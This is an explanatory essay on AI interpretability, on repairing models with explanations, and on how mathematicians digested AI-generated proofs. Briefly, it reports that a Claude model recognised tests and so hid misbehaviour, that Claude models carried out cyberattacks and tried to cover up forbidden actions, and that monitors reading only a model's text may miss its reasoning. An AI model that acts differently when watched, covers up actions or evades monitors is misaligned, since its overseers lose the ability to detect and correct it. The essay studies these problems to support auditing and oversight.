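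Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose a concrete safety problem and measure whether their methods help to solve it. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misbehaviour because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the pattern of activations linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They
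repaired the test without fully understanding how the model worked.

Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which they studied for much of 2024. They had measured progress by how closely these tools could reproduce a model's activations, but in hindsight they could not say what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be for the tool to be useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. It is similarly unclear how useful a natural language autoencoder is when its reconstruction score is 0.6 to 0.8, which is a good reason to give more weight to the auditing results.

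The post does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time. Nanda sounded less hopeful in an interview with Wiblin, who reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

Anthropic's interpretability team took a similar step a year after DeepMind's. It had mainly aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how these work together, but it now gives priority to research that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss problems. Another is that Claude models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Some of the monitors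 Anthropic runs on its products now use tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects to this approach. It argues that research judged only by practical results will favour whatever beats a simple baseline, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It says natural language autoencoders fail to provide understanding, because nobody can trace a sentence back to its cause, and also fail in practice, because the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for. Both criticisms of the readings are fair, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make them too. But the post goes too far in calling the method a practical failure, since agents with readings found the planted flaw at least four times as often as agents without them.

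Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, raised a more optimistic challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that the field gave up on studying neurons directly because it misread the early evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks short of space store unrelated ideas in the same neurons, a theory called superposition. If the theory is right, studying a single neuron reveals little, and researchers must first train a second model to separate the ideas.

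Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. On this account, neurons develop by coming to detect things related to what they already detect. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination was arbitrary.

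The essay also reports that researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of the old image classifier. After ordinary improvements to its design, with no change in its size or training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% were easy to understand. In Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses examined have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

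The new estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on what counts as one job and whether weak responses are included. Other researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture.

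The figures of 90% and 0.01% conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata's is about what individual neurons respond to and Hilton's is about how the whole model works. A model with 300,000 neurons, about the size of the one OpenAI studied in 2023, has about 45 billion pairs of neurons, and current models are far larger. Even with a clear label for each neuron, we would not know which combinations produce an answer, and Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question. The labels also need the two checks that Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied to earlier labels, which test whether the neuron responds to the described idea and nothing else, and whether changing the neuron alters what the model does.

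If the labels pass those checks, auditors will have firmer evidence to compare a reading with. When a reading indicates that a model suspects a test, they could look for neurons that respond to signs of a test and switch those neurons off to see what changes. They would still need a short account to decide which of the many neurons to examine first.

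## Attempts to repair models with the help of explanations

After an audit finds a fault, someone still has to repair the model by changing its inputs, its parts or its training data. Researchers first used small classifiers to test whether explanations help people do this, and have recently moved on to language models.

### Early successes with small classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately built the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after LIME showed them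 which patches of each picture mattered most.

After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow because they looked at the same pictures twice. The classifier's two mistakes were also clues that it relied on snow.

People with no training in machine learning improved a classifier in another of the team's experiments, though nobody repaired the wolf detector. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, partly by irrelevant clues such as authors' names. It was right on 94.0% of other posts from the same newsgroups, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects. Online workers saw ten posts, each with the ten words that LIME rated most important, and marked words to delete. The researchers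 retrained the classifier without those words and showed the result to new workers. Three rounds took under 11 minutes of work in total, and the retrained classifiers were much better at sorting the web pages.

An ordinary accuracy test would have hidden this fault. When the researchers cleaned the training data by hand, the new classifier did better on the web pages (69.0%) but worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%), so someone who tested only on the posts would have kept the worse classifier. The workers did better when a program chose posts that covered as many important words as possible than when it chose posts at random. But no group deleted words without LIME's help, for instance from a list of the most common words, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

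To correct a more complicated system, people need some idea of how it works. Kulesza and colleagues had earlier found that people who understood a recommender system better were also better at controlling it. Their 2013 study of soundness and completeness therefore measured understanding, and nobody in it attempted a repair. The 17 participants read explanations of a music recommender that chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of those trees, and the least sound replaced them with one rule about a single feature, such as loudness. The best participant scored only 8.4 out of 10 for understanding. Every participant at some point believed that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one of the sheets listed all its inputs.

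The 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues did test repair. It gave 77 people half an hour to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball, starting from only ten labelled messages. One group could only label more messages. The other could also see which words the program used, and could add words, remove them or change their importance. The program estimated how likely a word was in a hockey message as

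(F + p) / (sum of F + p over all words)

F is how often the word occurs in messages labelled as hockey, and p is a small extra count. Dragging a word's bar upwards increased p, as if the word had occurred more often.

People who were given explanations ended up with better classifiers. Their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for people who could only label messages. They also labelled fewer messages, an average of 47 compared with 182. But they had more powerful controls as well as explanations, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

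During the session, the labelling group's program used only the ten most informative words. The researchers later retrained everyone's classifier on all the words in the messages they had labelled, and the labelling group's classifiers scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. That comparison discarded the other group's changes to individual words, so it doesn't show how well the two kinds of correction would work together. It does suggest that people who can label examples quickly may do better to label more of them than to study explanations.

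### Faults that nobody suspects

Snow and authors' names are easy to recognise as bad reasons for a prediction. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw a model's predictions with one of three kinds of heat map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was normal, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on the background of the photographs.

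Most testers noticed that the faulty model's heat maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, and mostly gave its predictions as the reason. Separate measurements showed that the heat maps emphasised the background when a model relied on it, so the explanations contained evidence of the fault, but people were unsure how to interpret it.

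A larger study tested whether it helps to warn people about cues a model might rely on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend various dog breed classifiers. They told only some of the participants about the possible cues.

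| Median recommendation, from 1 to 5 | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat warier of the faulty model, but their rating of 3 was only the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject it. A concept score measures how far a model's output depends on an idea that the tester supplies, such as stripes, so it can't reveal that a model depends on an idea the tester hasn't thought of.

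Heat maps have a related weakness, because they can highlight only what is in the picture. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag, a tester who looks at 20 chosen at random has a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a tag. The researchers found that, for most heat-map methods, a faulty model's maps of ordinary images looked only weakly similar to a normal model's. An engineer with no normal model for comparison can make little use of that difference. Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect even for someone who knew about them.

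The heat maps also often highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. A better check, which requires no explanation of the model, is to add the tag to X-rays that lack it and count how often the prediction changes. The researchers used this check to confirm that their faulty models relied on the tag. People can often test directly for a cue they already suspect, so explanations would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody suspects, but this is where they have performed worst.

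*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, proposing another way to score explanation methods and arguing that some may be able to detect unknown cues. Even if they can, someone has to notice the cue and act on it, which the testers in 2020 often failed to do.

The problem also occurs in language models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine small models with planted habits, including one about Italian food. On prompts unrelated to a model's habit, the autoencoders' features were mostly noise.

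### Making the explanation part of the model

LIME's explanations are separate from the classifier, so editing one doesn't affect the classifier until someone retrains it. In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation is part of the computation. One part of the model, g, turns the input x into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and a second part, f, computes the output, f(g(x)), from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and joint narrowing. A radiologist who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can change it, and the model recalculates how severe the arthritis is.

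*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts. The typical error in the severity grade, which runs from 0 to 3, was between 0.42 and 0.44, about the same as for an ordinary model. Correcting two concepts cut the error to about 0.3. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds before any correction, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary model.

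The corrections came from stored labels, mostly by a single radiologist, and the researchers did not test people working with the model. In one version of the model, entering the true concept values made the grades slightly worse. Training had put too much weight on the final grade and too little on the concepts, so the score labelled "bone spurs" did not closely match real bone spurs.

Correcting a concept also repairs only one answer, and the model may misread the next X-ray in the same way. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a broader repair, in which people mark the concepts that a model should not use, and the developers remove those concepts and retrain the model. Computer science students marked the concepts in six trial sessions.

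Most language models have no such stage, but researchers can look for something similar in their activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an attempt to stop a classifier from using gender. The researchers built the classifier on a small language model and trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so sorting by gender fit the labels as well as sorting by profession.

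They then used a sparse autoencoder to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers. For each feature, they looked at the text that activated it most and at the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the job, including some that promoted words associated with women, and switched them off. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so the answers of a classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender about 50% of the time.

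| | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, then more training on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is one of the clearest documented repairs, and it needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Having people choose the features also worked at least as well as choosing 55 features automatically using the balanced data. When the researchers tried the same with single neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

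The last row of the table shows that a developer who has balanced data can get nearly the same result by training on it. The researchers had also planted the fault, so they knew that gender was the problem when they judged the features. People who did not know might have kept some of the 55 features or removed useful ones.

Other researchers have turned this kind of repair into a standard test of sparse autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the test to compare ways of training autoencoders, and the scores depended on both the training method and the language model. One good result with 55 features is therefore weak evidence that this kind of repair will work as well on other models.

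### Repairing language models through their training data

In recent work on larger language models, researchers often look for the fault in the training data. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that in 10,000 training examples for the language model Tulu 3, features for mathematics in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the answers. This was because answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tulu had also learned to write.

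In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) attempted repairs in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Their tool uses a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Another language model describes each group in words, and a person uses the descriptions to decide which habits the model should not learn.

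The tool predicted the effects of training fairly well. Across the groups of features, differences in the data accounted for about 90% of the variation in how the model's answers changed. For habits tied to one kind of prompt, they accounted for 58%. The tool also revealed that Dolci, a widely used public dataset, rewards some answers that comply with unsafe requests, and models trained on it did become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

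The researchers compared four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted habit, such as flattery. Developers can delete the examples or words that teach it. They can add a pattern for flattery to the model's activations during training, so that the model has less need to learn it. They can add an instruction to flatter the user during training and drop it afterwards. Or they can change the reward directly:

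r′ = r − λ × s

Here r is the original reward for an answer, s is a score for how flattering the answer is, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a flattery score of 1, while a plain answer has a reward of 1.5 and a score of 0. If λ is 0.8, the rewards become 1.2 and 1.5, so training favours the plain answer.

All four methods generally worked on habits the researchers had planted, such as mentioning goblins, though deleting words did less against broad traits like cheerfulness. Results on real faults were mixed. Only changing the reward fairly consistently made models refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones more often. The added instruction brought no consistent improvement. Adding a pattern to the activations worked poorly at first, because training weakened the pattern's effect on the model.

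Attempts to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually had the side effect of reducing others, such as emoji and tables. Some of the detectors labelled "bold" seem to have responded to heavy formatting in general, so their label was too narrow. Sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but also reduced the target habit less.

The method did worst on faults that appeared only with certain prompts. The researchers chose four: flattering people who asked about physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which test a question came from, and inventing web links in answers about sensitive subjects. Even the best repair produced a statistically reliable improvement only for the invented links. Deleting the fan fiction examples did not stop that fault from growing, and the researchers found many more such examples in data from an earlier stage of training. Stronger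 corrections for flattery only returned it to its level before preference training, and then began to lower the model's scores on general tests.

### What a repair needs

A repair needs a suspected fault, an explanation that identifies it, and a part that someone can change without affecting much else. The newsgroup classifier met all three conditions. Workers could tell that an author's name was a bad reason to call a post atheist, LIME listed such words, and the researchers could delete them. The first two conditions also held for flattery about physics, but the habit was too closely tied to the model's other behaviour to remove on its own.

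Most people who read an AI's explanation cannot change the model. A user who finds a bad step in a chatbot's reasoning can ask for a better answer, but the next user may get the same error. Developers can also change the training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, staff used readings of its activations to find mismatched training examples, which they could then remove.

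It is still unclear how much the explanations themselves contribute, because most of these experiments either gave people an explanation together with a new way to edit the model or had no group that tried the repair without an explanation. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) comes closer to a fair test, though it studied ordinary Python programs instead of models. Programmers fixed errors using either the standard error messages or versions rewritten by a language model. They found the rewritten messages easier to read and less demanding, but the messages did not significantly increase the number of errors they fixed or reduce the time or attempts they needed.

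## Reports from chess and mathematics: learning from reasoning stronger than one's own

The people who repaired the newsgroup classifier were better than it was at judging which words should count. Readers can't rely on having that advantage when the AI is the stronger reasoner. The best chess programs have long beaten every grandmaster, and in 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Experts have still learned from these systems, and mathematicians have improved some of the AI's arguments.

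### Chess ideas taught by example

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself without human supervision, so it may have found ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas and teach them to people. They searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from weaker ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if it was teachable, meaning another network could learn it from examples, and novel, meaning AlphaZero's games reflected it better than human games did. For each remaining pattern, they collected positions in which it mattered.

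Four top grandmasters first looked for the best move in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves, with no explanation in words, and tried new positions that called for the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

The study had only four players. If each were as likely to improve as to get worse by chance, all four would improve in one such study out of 16. Every player also saw the examples, so the study cannot separate what they learned from AlphaZero from what they gained by practising on unusual positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may hold knowledge that people lack but can grasp. The result gives some support to the claim that people can grasp it, at least if they are among the world's best players. It does not show whether a club player could learn the same ideas, or whether the grandmasters went on to win more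 games.

Finding the right move also doesn't prove that a grandmaster grasped AlphaZero's idea, because the grandmaster might have formed a different rule that happened to give the same moves. But showing moves without words has an advantage over the plain-language readings that auditors use. A move cannot contain a confabulation, and a strong player can test it by working out the opponent's replies.

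### Simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Unlike a chess example, where the player has to work out the reason for a move, a mathematical proof must include its reasons. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which computer scientists had used to argue that many problems are hard. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

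Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a factor that matters much less, it is

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that the program Lean had checked, though its bound is slightly weaker.

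Anthropic posted its own refutation a day later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted another proof. Both aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm, and Fortnow advises readers to start with O'Donnell's. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained.

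These simplifications differ from most simplified explanations people get from an AI. A summary of a reasoning trace keeps the conclusion but drops some of the support for it. O'Donnell and Kintali dropped part of the conclusion, the exact speed of the algorithm, and gave a complete argument for the rest. A reader can check such a proof in full without going back to the original.

Understanding the result more clearly also led to further results. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that it gives a new way for an ordinary computer to simulate an idealised one that always guesses correctly. Simulating T steps this way takes 2 to a power of steps, where the power grows more slowly than T. With the obvious method, that power grows in proportion to T.

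In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate something the paper does not mention: how large a problem must be before the algorithm does anything except try every combination. Even the fastest version needs 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The threshold is probably this high because the term log log n / √log n in the formula shrinks so slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables and falls only to about 0.05 at Szeider's threshold. The proof is correct, and ETH is false, but nobody will solve a practical problem faster with this algorithm.

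### What changed in the matrix multiplication proof

Mathematicians did more extensive work on another of OpenAI's results, a faster way to multiply matrices (square tables of numbers). The usual method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using his method repeatedly on blocks of larger matrices takes about n^2.81 operations. Decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's proof, dated 2 October 2026, reduced it to 9/4, or 2.25.

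*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of reusable tools in OpenAI's proofs, notes that the argument about matrix multiplication is 13 pages long but does not construct an algorithm. The argument puts limits on a family of numerical measures of difficulty, and a general theorem then implies that fast algorithms exist. A reader could accept every step and still not know how to multiply two matrices that quickly.

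*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) supplied an explicit algorithm. The paper's first version appeared on 20 October, two weeks after OpenAI released its proof, according to the reference list of *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026). Pass generalised a step in OpenAI's proof that gets three products of polynomials from one longer multiplication.

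A small case shows the idea. Suppose we want to multiply the same polynomial A by four others, P₁ to P₄, and all five have the form a + bz. Instead of four multiplications, we do three: A(P₁ − zP₂), A(P₂ − zP₃) and A(P₃ − zP₄). We then multiply the second result by z and the third by z², and add all three. The middle terms cancel:

A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + z²A(P₃ − zP₄) = AP₁ − z³AP₄

AP₁ has no terms above z², and z³AP₄ has none below z³, so we can read off both. The other two products then follow by subtraction. This saves a multiplication, but each input now has three coefficients instead of two, so we handle nine numbers instead of eight and gain nothing overall.

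With six polynomials and five multiplications, AP₁ stops at z² and the last product starts at z⁵, which leaves z³ and z⁴ empty. Part of a seventh product fits into this gap. Its other terms overlap the rest, but they carry a marker that lets a later step remove them. In general, c multiplications give c + 2 outputs, and the extra output makes the method worthwhile. Repeating the trick in many variables and in each dimension of the matrices gives algorithms with any exponent above

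(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is about 2.367 for c = 10, already below the old record, and about 2.261 for c = 100. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the whole expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The 3 comes from how much longer the polynomials become in each round, and the 2 from the extra outputs.

Pass's algorithm is no more practical than OpenAI's result, because the constants in its running time are enormous. But it is more useful to build on, because Pass states how efficient another construction of this kind would have to be to bring the exponent close to 2, which gave other researchers something definite to look for.

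Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, broke OpenAI's argument into five ingredients and a few rules for combining them. Their version works over every field (any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division), whereas OpenAI had covered only the complex numbers. They also covered non-square matrices. For example, multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² one takes barely more than n⁴ operations, and the answer alone has n⁴ entries.

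Amanov and colleagues then proved that no combination of these ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. They found no error in the argument but established its exact limit, so that nobody would waste time trying to get a lower exponent from it. This kind of criticism hardly appears in the experiments with lay readers or professionals.

*Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) added another explicit algorithm on 27 October. In November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a simplified proof that avoids the numerical measures OpenAI had used and holds over every field.

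### How much AI helped the people who simplified the proofs

Some of the simplifiers relied heavily on AI. Pass used OpenAI's Codex to study the original proof, explore possible constructions and formalise sketches, and used detailed prompts to write most of the text with it. Claude commented on the draft. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT in much the same way for the ETH proof. In both cases the authors say the main ideas were their own.

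These statements are the only evidence about who contributed what, and they may be unreliable. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects people to word such disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once departments use them to judge researchers. Nobody has compared these experts with equally skilled ones who worked without AI. The cases therefore show that people working with AI can improve an AI's proof within weeks, but not how long they would have taken without it.

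The sample is also selective. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. ETH and matrix multiplication are among the most famous problems in the field, so leading researchers dropped other work to read these proofs. It may be years before anyone simplifies a correct but unreadable proof of a minor result.

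### What a machine-checked proof gives

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow the argument, so the formal proof is a certificate, like Fok and Weld's maze routes. The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to. Szeider checked this for ETH and found the statement correct.

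On 24 November, OpenAI released the result that completed the work on matrix multiplication, a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no algorithm can do better. For *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) read the formal statement. It covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, while the written theorem also allows division and gives a specific minimum for every size of matrix. Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division does not change the exponent over infinite fields, but the specific minimum rests on the written proof alone. Maier could find this by reading a short file instead of a 111-page paper.

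The gap between written and formal mathematics can also hide errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry in October after someone found a sign error, and none had a formal version. Pass's proof has a formal version of about 3,600 lines, which the AI tool Aristotle produced in a single run, but Pass has not verified that the code matches the paper. OpenAI's formal proof of the 9/4 bound has about 20,700 lines, though much of that is general groundwork.

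Readers may be certain that a result is true and still lack a reason they can reuse. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 checking each step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. When Fortnow began to present the details, the adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". Fortnow gained a real understanding years later, when writing a different proof of the same result with Sophie Laplante.

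Fortnow had done by hand the checking that Lean does by machine. Lean could have certified the 9/4 bound without anyone learning that it comes from multiplying 3/2 by 3/2, or that OpenAI's ingredients could not take it lower. People learned these things by rebuilding the argument. The anecdote also shows that the problem is older than AI. Mathematicians have always simplified difficult proofs, and Fortnow points out that early versions of human proofs are often badly written too. *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) mentions another example, Terence Tao's "digestion" of the proof of Sendov's conjecture. The conjecture says that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie within a circle of radius 1, then within a distance of 1 from each zero there is a point where the polynomial's slope is zero.

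### Papers that their authors may not understand

Mathematicians could once assume that at least one person understood a new proof, because a person had written it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 survey replies from mathematicians, describes the norm that authors should understand their argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. People can now get an argument from an AI without being able to do any of these. AGMAI wants AI laboratories to release significant results responsibly, and asks them to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use.

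Hiring departments can test whether candidates understand their own papers. Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty has urged departments to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. One suggestion is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard. A candidate could rehearse the talk or learn an AI-written script, but the committee can interrupt, which is how Sipser found the gap in Fortnow's understanding. Fortnow also raises the possibility of an AI interview, but suspects that departments would be uneasy with it.

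### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Pass could generalise a step in OpenAI's proof because the proof had been published. People who use commercial chatbots often see only a summary of the reasoning trace, and they cannot repair an argument they don't have.

The steps of a proof can also be checked one at a time, and a correct step stays correct whatever happens later. Nobody can test an AI's reasons for rejecting a social project in this way. Chess falls between the two, because a player can rarely prove that a move is best but can work out the likely replies and see whether the position improves.

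How well readers can judge reasoning also depends on their expertise and time. Theorists who specialise in matrix multiplication spent days or weeks on the 9/4 proof, while the contractors who judged Kirchner and colleagues' mathematical solutions had 45 seconds for each. But expertise cannot make up for missing material. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had only a short argument for a diagnosis and one or two scans to check it against.

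Mathematics has another advantage, which depends less on its readers. How the model found a proof does not affect whether the proof is valid. The simplifiers were working on the argument rather than the model, so they did not need to know whether OpenAI's text was faithful to the model's computation. A loan applicant or an engineer tracing a fault does need to know whether the explanation they are given is faithful in this way.

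The simplifiers improved two pieces of AI reasoning, and other researchers can now build on the clearer versions, but the models that wrote the originals did not change. OpenAI's November proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 was more than eight times as long as its October proof and depended on other new manuscripts. Six days after the November proof was released, Maier knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed it.
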